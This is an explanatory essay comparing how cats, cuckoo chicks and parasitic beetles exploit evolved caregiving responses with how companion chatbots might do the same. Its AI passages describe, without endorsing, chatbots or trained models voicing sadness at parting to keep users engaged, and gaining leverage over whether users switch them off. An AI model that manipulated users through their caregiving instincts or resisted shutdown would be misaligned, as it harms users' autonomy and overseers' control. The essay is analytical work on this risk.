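# How animals and AI systems gain influence through people's evolved social responses

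## What it means to gain influence through evolved responses

Animals and some machines can influence people by triggering responses that people already have, without reasoning with them. Many of these responses evolved for dealing with other people, above all children. For example, a hungry cat cries outside its owner's bedroom door at five in the morning. The owner finds the noise harder and harder to ignore, and eventually gets up and fills the bowl. The next morning the cat cries again, perhaps a little earlier.

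A hungry flatmate could give the owner reasons, by explaining about the missed dinner or promising to cook tomorrow, or could trick the owner by setting the alarm clock forward. All of these require some understanding of what the owner believes and wants. The cat doesn't need this understanding, because people find sounds of distress hard to ignore.

The two routes often overlap, since a cry also tells the owner that the cat is awake and probably hungry. They are easier to tell apart when the owner already knows everything the cry could convey, and knows that the cat ate at midnight, is healthy and can easily last until seven. If the owner gets up anyway, the information in the cry was not the reason.

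### Signals and cues

Biologists have argued for decades over what counts as communication. The encyclopedia entry *Communication* (Billings and Blumstein, 2019) lists three points that most biologists accept: there is a sender and a receiver, there is a signal, and natural selection shaped that signal for communicating. The last point separates signals from cues. An owl that finds a mouse by the movement of the grass is using a cue, because the movement is only a by-product of the mouse's search for food.

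Requiring that signals be shaped by natural selection is too narrow for a subject that includes house-trained cats and commercial software. More broadly, a signal is a feature or act of one party that changes another's behaviour and has its present form because it has had that effect. A cat's cry at the bedroom door is a signal if the cat keeps crying there because the door has opened before. A limp from a sore paw is a cue, even though it leads the owner to go to the vet, but it becomes a signal if it outlasts the injury because limping has brought treats.

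Signals often begin as cues. The bared teeth of a threatening dog evolved from small lip movements that came just before a bite. Classical ethologists, who studied animal behaviour as an evolved trait, thought that evolution then exaggerated the movement to make the message clearer. The zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued the reverse (recounted in Owren, Rendall and Ryan, 2010, *Redefining animal signaling*). In their view, the small movements had revealed what the dog was about to do. Once other animals were reacting to them, a bigger and more uniform snarl affected onlookers more while revealing less about what that particular dog would do.

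### Two senses of manipulation

That reading of the snarl rested on a general claim about communication. In 1978 Dawkins and Krebs described communication as something a sender does to a receiver's senses to change the receiver's behaviour to the sender's advantage. They called this manipulation, and their account does not require the sender to intend it or know why it works. Manipulation in this biological sense is influence that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Billings and Blumstein give the example of the white-winged shrike, which feeds in mixed flocks. It calls when it detects a predator, and the flock dives for cover. Sometimes it also calls when there is no predator and feeds without competition while the others hide, which benefits the shrike whether or not it has any idea what the other birds believe.

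Critics objected that the 1978 account treated receivers as passive dupes. Receivers evolve too, and the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that they come to ignore misleading signals and that the surviving signals therefore tend to be honest. In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins revised their view to say that senders manipulate and receivers "mind-read", using small outward signs to predict what another animal will do. A gain on either side favours countermeasures on the other, so the two evolve in an arms race.

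According to the revised account in *Animal signals* (Krebs and Dawkins, 1984), an animal's habit of reading a manipulator is quite likely what opens it to manipulation, because the habit gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". On this view, the owners who have learned to notice their cat's every mood are also the easiest for the cat to wake.

Researchers still disagree about where the race between signallers and receivers settles. Billings and Blumstein hold that signals are honest on average, since a flock that heard mostly false alarms would stop diving in response. Owren and colleagues doubt that receivers can force signallers to be completely honest. They expect selection to continue until signallers find a weakness that receivers cannot easily fix, and they think receivers probably often end up somewhat worse off. The two positions are closer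 than they sound, because signals can be honest on average and still include a small but persistent share that exploit receivers.

The form of the signal should also depend on how far the two parties' interests diverge. Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* summarizes Krebs and Dawkins's prediction that conflict produces signals that take more and more effort, while common interest produces signals that take little, or "conspiratorial whispers". A household cat offers a loose parallel, since a glance at the bowl is enough at dinner time but only prolonged crying works at five in the morning. The prediction is about evolution, though, and a single cat's habits owe a good deal to learning.

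Outside biology, the word "manipulation" usually implies blame. In the ethical sense, it means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement rather than informing it. Influence can be manipulative in only one of the two senses. A nurse who shames a patient into taking a useful medicine manipulates in the ethical sense, even though the patient benefits. The shrike manipulates in the biological sense, but nobody would blame it. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation in the ethical sense requires intent. This dispute matters more for software than for shrikes, because any intention behind the software may belong to a company rather than to the program.

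### Responses that exist before the signal

A new signal needs a receiver that will react to it, and often the receiver already has a sensory bias, a readiness to respond to certain stimuli that exists before a given signaller makes use of it. Owren and colleagues give the example of the túngara frog. Males attract females with a call known as a whine, and sometimes add a short "chuck". The whine alone is enough, but the chuck makes the call markedly more attractive. This seems to be because one organ in the female's ear is most sensitive around the strongest frequency of the whine, and another around the strongest frequency of the chuck.

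A comparison between species makes the case persuasive. Only túngara frogs and their closest relatives produce chucks, yet the added chuck also attracts females of species whose males never make the sound. Those females cannot have evolved the preference in response to their own males' chucks. Most likely, the sensitivity came first and túngara males later began to exploit it. Nobody can run the same comparison on people and cats, but the order of events is hardly in doubt there either, because people were answering the cries of infants long before there were house cats.

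A bias may also have no upper limit. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen reported in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) that oystercatchers, a kind of shorebird, would usually pass over an egg of normal size and try to sit on a model egg far larger than any they could lay. The model is a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural trigger that draws a stronger response than the natural one. A preference for bigger eggs probably did the birds no harm as long as real eggs came in a narrow range of sizes. Endler and Basolo (1998) similarly argue that in courtship, a simple open-ended preference for more size, volume or brightness is enough to keep mating signals changing. People may respond in the same way to exaggerated forms of the baby schema, the infant-like features they tend to find cute.

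### Seeking comfort and giving it

Two sets of human motives matter most for cats and chatbots, and they are easy to confuse because people call both love. The attachment system moves a person to seek comfort and safety from someone in particular. The caregiving system moves a person to protect and comfort someone who seems needy or distressed. According to Bowlby (1969) in *Attachment and Loss*, the founding work of attachment theory, people direct attachment towards someone they see as better able to cope with the situation, and caregiving towards someone they see as less able.

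The attachment and caregiving systems work together between parent and child. *The Disorganized Attachment–Caregiving System* (Solomon and George, 2011) describes how a frightened child cries or clings, which ordinarily prompts the parent to give comfort that calms the child. Adults can switch roles, and Bowlby thought that partners in a marriage commonly do and that this is healthy. *Neural basis of attachment-caregiving systems interaction* (Lenzi, Trentini and colleagues, 2015) reviewed imaging studies and found that the two systems involve partly overlapping brain areas. The distinction concerns what a person is trying to do, and one relationship can involve both. For example, someone might sit with their cat for comfort after a bad day, and care for it by getting up at five to feed it.

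Caregiving does not depend on real danger. In *The Complexity of the Caregiving System*, Cassidy (2000) asks why a parent would soothe a child who is afraid of thunder when the parent knows the child is safe. One of several answers is that soothing helps the parent find out whether something else is wrong, since a child who stays inconsolable may have a splinter or an illness that the parent has missed. Perhaps the most basic answer is that evolution has made a child's distress, including the pitch of the sound, unpleasant to the parent, who acts to make it stop, much as the cat's owner does.

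A signal of need shifts the odds of a response but does not trigger one automatically, and the size of the shift varies between people and from day to day. Cassidy lists fatigue, hormones, cultural beliefs and competing demands among the things that raise or lower a parent's readiness to respond, and notes that a father may be laxer during the Super Bowl than after it. A person's susceptibility to a signal is how much their behaviour shifts in response to it.

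People and monkeys can direct attachment at things that offer them no protection. Reviewers raised this against Bowlby's claim that attachment serves to protect the young, pointing out that infant monkeys cling to dummy mothers and children to favourite blankets. Bowlby conceded the observation but reasonably replied that behaviour can fix on an unsuitable object without losing its function, just as sexual behaviour can.

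### Where the cleverness sits

A frog's call can match the tuning of the female ear even though no frog understands ears. When a signal fits its receiver well, some process must have produced the fit, but that process can happen entirely outside the signaller.

The frog's call evolved through natural selection. Males whose calls excited females left more offspring, and over many generations the call came to match the females' hearing. Trial-and-error learning does something similar within one lifetime, and it can fit a signal to a single household. Owren and colleagues note that cats, like dogs and monkeys, produce their calls mainly through older brain structures tied to emotion, whereas human speech depends on the cortex. So the cat's cry may start as little more than agitation. If the cat cries in the kitchen, in the hall and outside the bedroom, but gets breakfast only when it cries outside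 the bedroom, it will learn to cry there. It can learn this by remembering what worked, without understanding its owner's mind.

A designer can also fit a product's features to people's social responses. An engineer might make a toy robot with large eyes that whimpers when its user puts it down. The engineer may know how the whimper affects people, even though the robot knows nothing. The designer may have a commercial motive. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out that companies typically earn money from engagement with companion chatbots, which are built for an ongoing personal relationship with the user. These companies therefore have an incentive to add features that arouse the user's caregiving.

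The remaining source is a training process, which can produce such features without anyone asking for them. A developer has a language model generate many replies and scores them, for example by users' ratings or by how long people go on chatting. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If replies that express sadness at parting score a little better than cheerful ones, the model will gradually come to express sadness more often when users leave. This can happen without the model having any plan to keep them talking.

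These processes often work together, but at different speeds. Selection on frogs takes generations, while a company with many users can compare two versions of a farewell message in days and keep the one that got more people to stay. The quality of a signal is weak evidence of the signaller's intelligence in all these cases, because it depends on how much feedback the process had about what influences the receiver and how many rounds it ran.

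### The question for modest AI systems

If a cat can get a person out of bed this way, a fairly simple machine might do as much or more. A modest AI system, such as a scripted robot or a small chatbot, is one that could not win its user over by better reasoning or planning. The question is whether such a system can gain leverage, meaning the ability to do more than hold a person's attention for another ten minutes of chat. A system with leverage can change what a person does on important matters, such as how they spend their money, whom they stop seeing, or whether they agree to switch the system off.

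The comparison with cats doesn't settle whether chatbots gain influence in the same way, because a cat has a warm body and a long shared history with people, and a chatbot has neither. A chatbot also uses language, which makes it harder to tell whether it is influencing people by giving them reasons or by triggering an evolved response. "I'll be lonely if you go" has the form of a reason, and a user who believes it may treat it as one. The test of the well-informed owner helps here too. If the sentence keeps users from leaving even when they are quite sure that the program feels nothing, it is triggering an evolved response, as a cat's cry does.

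Persuasion by highly capable models is a separate problem. The strongest systems of 2026 can tailor an argument to a particular person's beliefs, answer objections, and sound hurt while doing it, so they can influence people through both argument and evolved social responses. When such a model changes someone's mind, it is hard to tell how much was due to the argument and how much to the tone. This is much easier to tell with a less capable system, because it can offer little argument.

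## Why a response that protects offspring can be exploited

A parent who hears a cry at night has to decide whether to get up before knowing the cause. The child may be ill or may only want company, and the two cries can sound the same. The parent may stay in bed when the child is ill or get up when nothing is wrong. Without better evidence, a parent who makes one of these mistakes less often will make the other more often.

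Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, argued that false alarms and misses have rarely been equally harmful over evolutionary history. Natural selection should then favour a bias towards the less harmful mistake, even if it leads to more mistakes overall. They developed the idea for courtship. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, extended it to snakes, spoiled food and hostile strangers, and set it out mathematically. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls the protective version the smoke detector principle. People accept that a detector will sometimes go off over burnt toast, because a less sensitive one might not go off in a fire.

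### The error-cost threshold

For a cry, the argument needs only three quantities. Let p be the probability that the need is real, B the benefit of helping a real infant, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm, with B and C in the same unit. Compared with doing nothing, responding gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It pays on average when

p·B > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

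Suppose that B is 100 and C is 2. These numbers are only illustrative, but they reflect that losing a child is far worse for a parent than losing an hour of sleep. The threshold is then 2/102, or just under 2%. A parent who answers one real cry and 49 false ones gains 100 and loses 98, for a net gain of 2. At 50 false cries for each real one, the gains and losses are equal, and above 50 the parent is better off staying in bed.

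Haselton and Nettle's own version also accounts for the quality of the evidence. In one example, an animal sees a long thin shape in a place with nine times as many sticks as snakes. Fleeing from a stick costs 1 unit, and failing to flee from a snake costs 50. The animal does best to flee even if a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to look like that. Since snakes are also rarer, the animal should flee even when the odds are about fifty to one against a snake. The threshold for the cry is the same because the ratio of the two costs is the same.

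A threshold this low makes the response easy to exploit. With the same numbers, a parent who hears nine real cries and one false one in a week could answer more than 400 further false cries before responding stopped being worthwhile. In practice, C would rise long before that, because getting up sixty times a day would soon exhaust the parent. But a moderate number of false cries barely reduces the value of responding, so selection against the response is weak.

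A new animal or AI system that sounds like an infant also benefits from a sensory bias that evolved in response to real infants. Natural selection can weaken the response only after it has harmed many of those who respond.

A receiver can be exploited without being fooled. Haselton and Nettle count an animal as believing something if it acts as though it were true, but McKay and Efferson point out that behaviour can be biased even when belief isn't. A parent may correctly judge that a cry is 95% likely to be a false alarm and still be right to get up.

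Similar reasoning may apply to how readily people detect other agents. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that wrongly suspecting an agent behind an odd arrangement of twigs is less harmful than overlooking a rival. Haselton and Nettle connect this with a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watching simple shapes move found it hard not to see them as chasing, wanting and escaping. Children show the same tendency by the age of four.

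This shows that a low threshold would have been beneficial, but not that one evolved. Fox (2024) points out in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt* that the theory lacks direct evidence of the genes or evolutionary stages involved. Studies of birds that raise other species' young provide firmer evidence about exploitation, because experimenters can swap the chicks and play the calls.

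### One chick that sounds like a brood

About 1% of bird species are brood parasites, which lay their eggs in other species' nests and leave the hosts to raise the young. The common cuckoo chick usually hatches before the host's eggs. Within hours, still naked and blind, it pushes those eggs out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves. By then it may weigh six times as much as they do.

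Many of these hosts throw out strange eggs but accept the strange chick. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, reports an explanation by the biologist Arnon Lotem. If a host learned what its young look like from its first brood, and that brood was a cuckoo, it would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. A host that simply accepts any chick in its nest loses a brood now and then but avoids this mistake, so it does better on average.

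A cuckoo chick needs more than its hosts' acceptance to get enough food. In 1998 Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested what else it needs, using reed warblers as hosts. When they replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same weight as a cuckoo, the warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo, so size alone doesn't explain how much a cuckoo is fed.

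The cuckoo's calls drew the extra feeding. A single reed warbler chick calls about once every three seconds, a whole brood 3.6 times a second, and one cuckoo 5.6 times a second, which to human ears sounds like several hungry chicks. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the lone blackbird or thrush, the warblers fed it as much as they would a cuckoo. A recording of a reed warbler brood worked equally well. At nests with ordinary broods, playing cuckoo or brood calls increased feeding but playing a single warbler chick's calls did not, so the effect did not come simply from added noise.

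Davies suggests that reed warblers judge how much food to bring by both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A cuckoo has only one mouth to show, and its rapid calling makes up for the missing ones. Exaggeration does not work on every feature, though. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested the long-held idea that the cuckoo's bright red mouth is a supernormal stimulus. They artificially reddened the mouths of robin, dunnock and reed warbler chicks, and the parents gave those chicks no extra food.

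The cuckoo's calls are also partly honest. Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, found that the chick's begging varies with its hunger, and that it grows at about the same rate as four reed warbler chicks together, so it needs roughly a brood's worth of food. But the calls mislead the hosts about whose need it is, and feeding the cuckoo does nothing for the hosts' own reproduction.

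Reed warblers can trust their own chicks' begging calls because the chicks have reasons to beg in moderation. Begging uses energy, and a chick that takes too much food harms siblings that share its genes. A parasite has no such relatives in the nest. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002), reviewing begging in parasitic cowbirds, note that this can change how much a chick loses by begging, and therefore how honest its begging is. The parents' response evolved with chicks that had something to lose by exaggerating, and the cuckoo exploits that response without facing the same restraint.

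Some parasites adjust their signals within their lifetime. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (ten Cate, 2021) describes bronze-cuckoo chicks that changed their calls to match a new host after researchers moved them to its nest. A chick can do this by repeating whichever calls bring more food, as a cat learns which door to cry at.

### A beetle that ants feed as their own young

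An insect can use chemistry to exploit parental care. Larvae of the beetle *Atemeles pubicollis* live in the nests of *Formica* ants, which treat them like their own. Hölldobler (1967), in *Zur Physiologie der Gast-Wirt-Beziehungen (Myrmecophilie) bei Ameisen*, studied these larvae and those of a related beetle. Both beg much as ant larvae do, but more intensely. Hölldobler tracked radioactively labelled food through the colony and showed that the beetle larvae compete strongly with the ants' own brood for food.

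The beetle larvae also secrete substances that strongly attract ants, which lick them off. Hölldobler extracted these substances with acetone and soaked dummies in the extract, and the ants treated the dummies like brood. The dummies could not beg or move, so the chemicals were enough to make the ants care for them. The experiment doesn't show how much begging adds when a live larva is competing for food.

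*Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Lomechusoides strumosus* (Hölldobler, Kwapich and Haight, 2018) describes how adult beetles of this group get into defended ant colonies by producing compounds that calm the ants and prompt them to adopt the intruder. Once inside, the beetles take food from the ants and eat their brood. (The genus *Atemeles* is now called *Lomechusa*, so older and newer accounts can seem to describe different animals.) In *Reigning cats and dogs* (1997), the psychologist John Archer, who regards pets as social parasites, finds this beetle a more useful parallel to them than the cuckoo.

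### What keeps exploitation in check

Parasites have not taken over every nest, partly because hosts evolve defences. Birds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, seldom reject an odd egg. Suitable hosts often do, which suggests that rejection evolved in response to cuckoos. Cuckoos have evolved in turn. Where hosts reject unfamiliar eggs, the cuckoos that specialise in them mostly lay eggs that closely match the host's. Dunnocks do not reject odd eggs, and the cuckoos that specialise in them lay pale brown spotted eggs that look unlike the dunnocks' plain turquoise ones.

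Defences have an error cost of their own. Davies and colleagues worked it out for reed warblers facing a cuckoo egg that resembles theirs:

| | Warbler accepts every egg | Warbler tries to reject the cuckoo's egg |
|---|---|---|
| Nest without a cuckoo egg | 4 eggs of its own survive | 3.6 on average, because it sometimes throws out its own |
| Nest with a cuckoo egg | 0, because the cuckoo chick ejects them | 1.75 on average |

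A reed warbler that tries to reject an egg gains 1.75 eggs if its nest contains a cuckoo egg and loses 0.4 if it doesn't. With B as 1.75 and C as 0.4, the formula for the cry shows that rejection is worthwhile only when the chance of a cuckoo egg is above about 19%. Cuckoos lay in about 6% of reed warbler nests across Britain, so most warblers do better to accept the risk. But they respond to signs of danger. They rejected only 3% of well-matched model eggs, but 56% when researchers had also placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest.

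Some hosts may also not have had time to adapt. In North America the brown-headed cowbird, another brood parasite, spread into new areas as people cleared the forests. Grassland and scrub birds that have long lived with it reject its eggs more than forest birds that met it recently, even allowing for how much damage a cowbird does to each species. Davies concludes that hosts probably tolerate foreign eggs partly because of this lag and partly because of stable trade-offs like the reed warbler's. Researchers know much less about defences against chicks. According to *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026), some hosts reject foreign nestlings, but most research has concerned eggs.

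A parasite also needs its host to keep feeding it. Reed warblers can bring food faster for short periods than they do for a cuckoo chick, which gets about as much as an average brood. Davies suggests that making the hosts work harder may not benefit the chick if it comes to rely on a rate they cannot sustain.

Finally, an exaggerated signal can fail with the wrong receiver. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested cuckoo calls on barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos mainly use Oriental reed warblers as hosts and only occasionally lay in swallows' nests. They fixed a loudspeaker near each nest and filmed the parents for an hour at a time while the speaker was silent, played the calls of swallow chicks, or played the calls of cuckoo chicks raised by warblers. In 2023 they added calls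 from a cuckoo raised by swallows. The experiment covered 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023.

The researchers expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding, but the calls reduced it. Males made fewer feeding visits during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females made fewer visits only during the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos, and the evidence for any effect on females was weaker.

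Some details of the design limit what we can conclude. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings. This might explain why the response to them was weaker than the response to swallow calls, but it is unlikely to explain why it was weaker than the response to silence. The silent hour always came first, although the researchers allowed for order in their analysis. All the swallow-raised calls came from one unusually old chick. The experiment also doesn't show whether the calls were too intense for swallows or were the wrong kind of sound.

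Other species have reacted in the opposite way. Tian and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, and the calls of a South American cowbird did the same with great tits, which are not among its hosts. Exaggerated begging therefore works on some species that the parasite never uses, but begging that works on one host may not work on another.

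### Which limits carry over to people

People who meet a new kind of signaller, such as a talking machine, are in much the same position as the forest birds that had only recently met cowbirds. Genetic change is far too slow to help people deal with a new product.

Even birds have faster defences. At Wicken Fen in England, the share of reed warbler nests with a cuckoo egg fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in the mid-1990s. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected badly matched model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies judges this drop in rejection too fast for genetic change and attributes it to individual birds adjusting their behaviour. People can adjust too, and they can warn each other. Most city dwellers have learned to ignore car alarms, though the noise is still unpleasant.

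Fox argues that people have an evolved ability to raise or lower the amount of evidence they require before they believe something, using experience and what others tell them. On this view, learning explains biases in belief and doubt about things that people can't perceive directly, while biases in perception and in aversive emotional reactions may well be inherited. Within a few years, culture can change people's beliefs about whether a machine suffers, but their discomfort at hearing it sob is an emotional reaction and may change much less.

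People may also have to be almost certain that the distress is fake before their doubt protects them. With the illustrative numbers above, a person who thought there was a 3% chance that the distress was real would still be above the threshold for responding.

The limits on the parasite's side seem weaker for commercial software. A cuckoo chick needs two particular birds to stay fit for about five weeks, whereas a company with millions of users can survive even if it exhausts some of them. The company can also quickly replace a signal that puts people off, as the cuckoo calls seem to have put off the swallows, so the signals may change faster than culture can adapt to them.

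Learned defences have drawbacks for people as well. The user of a labelled chatbot knows which messages come from a program, but a plea for help from a stranger online has no such label. Someone who learns to ignore these pleas because so many are automated will also ignore some people in real trouble, just as a reed warbler, which often can't tell which egg is the cuckoo's, throws out some of its own.

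## How cats' calls draw on the human response to infant cries

Reed warblers give a cuckoo chick extra food because its calls sound like a hungry brood. Cats may gain something similar from people by sounding a little like a hungry baby. How plausible this is depends partly on how a baby's cry affects adults, which researchers have measured in some detail.

### What an infant's cry does to adults

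A baby's cry has a high, unsteady pitch. According to the brain-imaging study *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct*, its melody usually falls, or rises and then falls, often with a tremor and sudden changes in the overtones. When a baby is in mild discomfort, its vocal folds vibrate regularly and produce a fairly clean tone. A baby in pain forces air through them harder, which makes the vibration irregular and the cry rough. Adults rely on this roughness to judge how much pain the baby is in. Corvin, Massenet and colleagues (2025) note in *Nonlinear acoustic phenomena affect the perception of pain in human baby cries* that a cry conveys how distressed a baby is but doesn't seem to convey why.

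Rough cries also affect the listener's body. In *Nonlinear acoustic phenomena tune the adults' facial thermal response to baby cries*, Lego, Cornec and colleagues (2025) used a thermal camera to measure the facial temperature of 41 adults without children while they listened to babies crying in the bath or during a vaccination. Facial temperature depends on blood flow, which the nervous system adjusts without conscious effort. The rougher the cry, the more closely the listeners' facial temperature followed its changes in loudness, in both men and women. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they don't know whether the reaction reflects sympathy or irritation. Either could help a baby, since an irritated parent may also get up to stop the crying.

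Crying also slows people down at other tasks. In *Infant Cries Rattle Adult Cognition* (2016), Dudek, Faress and colleagues played students two seconds of a baby crying or laughing, then showed them a word and asked them to press a key for the colour of its letters, which is harder when the word names a different colour. The 12 students in the final analysis took an average of 808 milliseconds after a cry and 780 after a laugh. The difference is small, and the experiment used only one recording of each sound. But responses were also slower with cries in a second experiment, which played the sounds during the task.

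In *Sex-Specific Automatic Responses to Infant Cries*, Messina, Cattaneo and colleagues (2016) tested whether hearing a cry prepares people to move. They stimulated the brain area that controls movement with magnetic pulses and measured how strongly muscles in the hand and upper arm twitched. In ten women, the hand muscle twitched more strongly when the pulse came 100 milliseconds after a cry began than when it came at the start. That is too soon for a deliberate reaction. The effect disappeared when the researchers raised the pitch of the cries by 400 Hz, and ten men showed no response specific to the natural cry. The difference between the sexes is uncertain because the study tested so few people and used cries from only one baby.

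### The cry inside the purr

Karen McComb, who studies animal communication at the University of Sussex, began to wonder about purring because her cat, Pepo, kept waking her with a purr she found hard to ignore. Other owners described similar behaviour. The purring was difficult to record because the cats tended to fall silent or leave when strangers arrived. The university's *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation* describes how the team trained owners to record their cats at home, both when the cats were asking for food and when they were purring for other reasons.

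McComb, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *The cry embedded within the purr*, played purrs from ten cats to 50 people, with all the recordings set to the same loudness so that volume could not explain the listeners' reactions. The listeners judged the purrs cats made while seeking food to be more urgent and less pleasant than the others. People who had never owned a cat also heard this difference, although Why Evolution Is True's *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (2015) reports that it was larger among owners.

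An ordinary purr is a low rumble at about 25 to 30 Hz. The food-seeking purrs also contained a much higher sound, with a peak between 220 and 520 Hz and an average of 380 Hz. McComb told Discovery News in 2009 that the cat probably makes this sound by voicing a cry with the inner edges of its vocal folds while purring. The stronger the peak, the more urgent and unpleasant the purr seemed to listeners.

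That correlation did not rule out the possibility that something else about the food-seeking purrs made them sound urgent. The researchers resynthesised the purrs without the high-pitched cry and played people the two versions in pairs. Listeners judged the purrs without the cry significantly less urgent. They did not find them more pleasant, which the researchers attributed to the altered purrs being less harmonic. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the cry makes a purr sound urgent, but weaker evidence about what makes it unpleasant.

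### Does the purr exploit a response to babies?

McComb and colleagues also suggested, more speculatively, that the purr exploits a sensitivity to cries that mammals evolved for raising their young, and that cats learn to exaggerate the cry because their owners respond to it.

The main evidence that cats' purrs draw on the human response to infant cries is that the cry in the purr has a similar frequency to a baby's. It is at 380 Hz, well within the range of the 23 infant cries that Lego and colleagues used, which averaged 478 Hz overall and from 273 to 924 Hz in single recordings. But a similar pitch isn't enough to make a sound resemble a baby's cry, since a flute playing the G above middle C is also close to 380 Hz and doesn't sound like a baby in need.

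Pitch alone does not explain how people react to animal calls. In *Pawsitively sad*, Parsons, LeBeau and colleagues (2019) asked 561 students to rate sounds from −4 (very sad) to +4 (very happy). Cats' meows averaged −0.85. Dogs' whines averaged −1.68, almost the same as babies' cries at −1.69, even though the whines and meows did not reliably differ in pitch. Human adults' cries were rated saddest, at −2.17. People may therefore be responding to signs of distress in general, including babies' cries.

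Some evidence supports the wider idea that mammals have a sensitivity tied to infant care. Male cats do not look after kittens, and *Female cats, but not males, adjust responsiveness to arousal* (Konerding, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2016) found that only females responded differently depending on how agitated a kitten's call was. Testing the idea in people would require comparing their responses to these purrs with their responses to other sounds of the same pitch and roughness that don't resemble a cry. It would also help to know whether the people who react most strongly to babies react most strongly to these purrs.

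The second conclusion, about learning, fits what owners report. McComb suspects that ordinary purrs already contain a faint version of the cry, so a cat would only have to learn that a stronger one gets its owner up sooner. McComb told HealthDay (2009) that cats "have years to train up their owners". Not all cats purr this way. The habit seems to develop most often in cats that live one-to-one with an owner, while meowing seems more common in busy households, where a purr might go unnoticed. One would expect this pattern if cats keep whichever call works in their home. But the researchers compared the same cats in different situations and did not follow them as they grew up, so they did not observe the learning.

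The limits of the owner's patience may also explain why the cry comes inside a purr. McComb suggests that a plain purr would let the owner go back to sleep, and that an outright meow would probably get the cat thrown out of the bedroom. Cat owners differ in this way from the hosts of a cuckoo chick, which never remove the chick however insistently it calls.

### What domestication did to the meow

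Adult cats meow mostly at people and seldom at each other. *The Complexity of Communication in Mammals*, a 2026 review, describes domestic cats as much more vocal than their wild ancestor, the African wildcat. Free-ranging domestic cats are much quieter than pets, even when they live in groups.

Nicholas Nicastro compared the meows of domestic cats and African wildcats in 2004 and found that people considered the domestic ones more pleasant. The purr appears to work partly by being unpleasant, but this doesn't contradict Nicastro's finding because the two concern different comparisons. A cat whose voice is generally tolerable is more likely to keep its home, and it can still benefit from sounding more urgent than usual when it is hungry.

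*Meows encode less individual information than purrs* (Russo, Schild and Knörnschild, 2025) compared how well the two calls identify individual cats. The researchers recorded 27 cats in homes and shelters in Berlin, collecting meows while the cats waited for food or other attention and purrs while someone petted them. They expected meows to identify the cat better because cats direct them at people, but purrs identified it better. Using equal numbers of calls from the same eight cats, a statistical method matched 64.4% of meows and 85.5% of purrs to the right cat, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

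Russo and colleagues also estimated that a meow carries 2.65 bits of information about the cat's identity and a purr 4.47 bits. A listener could therefore in principle tell apart about 6 cats by their meows (2^2.65) and about 22 by their purrs (2^4.47), since each bit doubles the number of distinguishable individuals.

Each cat's purr may be distinctive only as a by-product of anatomy, which would make it a cue to the cat's identity and not a signal that evolved to convey it. A cat's larynx can produce purring frequencies without any input from the nerves, so the sound depends heavily on the shape of the throat. A cat varies its meow with the situation, which makes the meow harder to recognize as that cat's. This probably does the cat little harm, because an owner nearby can usually see which cat is meowing.

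Finally, the researchers compared 63 meows from four domestic cats with 185 from five wild species, and found that the domestic meows varied more than those of any wild species. This result is less secure because the wild recordings came from a museum archive, and differences in recording conditions could explain some of the gap. The African wildcat is the most important comparison, but the sample included only six of its meows, from three animals.

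### Evolution and learning in the same call

Russo and colleagues think that both evolution and learning made the meow more variable. Cats that got more food and shelter by calling to people would have left more kittens. Selection could therefore have favoured cats that called to people readily and could easily change their calls, without favouring any particular meow.

Each cat could then learn which meows work with its owner in which situations. A cat might learn to give a short meow by the fridge and a long one by the garden door because its owner happened to respond to them there. As the owner learns the calls and responds faster, the cat has more reason to use them. Biologists call this process ontogenetic ritualisation. Because it happens separately in every home, meows would vary widely across the population even if all the cats had the same genes.

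Free-ranging cats are quiet even though they belong to the same species as pets, which suggests that experience matters a good deal. The difference between domestic cats and wildcats is harder to interpret, because it would isolate the effect of evolution only if the wildcats had also grown up in people's homes. Why Evolution Is True proposes studying the cry in the purr in kittens hand-raised from birth. This would rule out learning from the mother, but the kittens could still learn from whoever fed them.

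Selection for persuasive purrs may also be weaker now than it once was, because a neutered cat can use its purr to get food but can't pass the trait on. People do still favour some cats over others when choosing from a shelter.

### Why a vague call can still work

People understand meows poorly, which is odd if meows are for communicating with people. In *Classification of domestic cat (Felis catus) vocalizations* (2003), Nicastro and Owren asked people to match meows from 12 cats to five situations. The listeners did only modestly better than chance. They were more accurate with a series of calls than with a single one, and people who had lived with cats did better than others on single calls. Nicastro and Owren concluded that meows are unspecific, somewhat negative sounds that attract attention.

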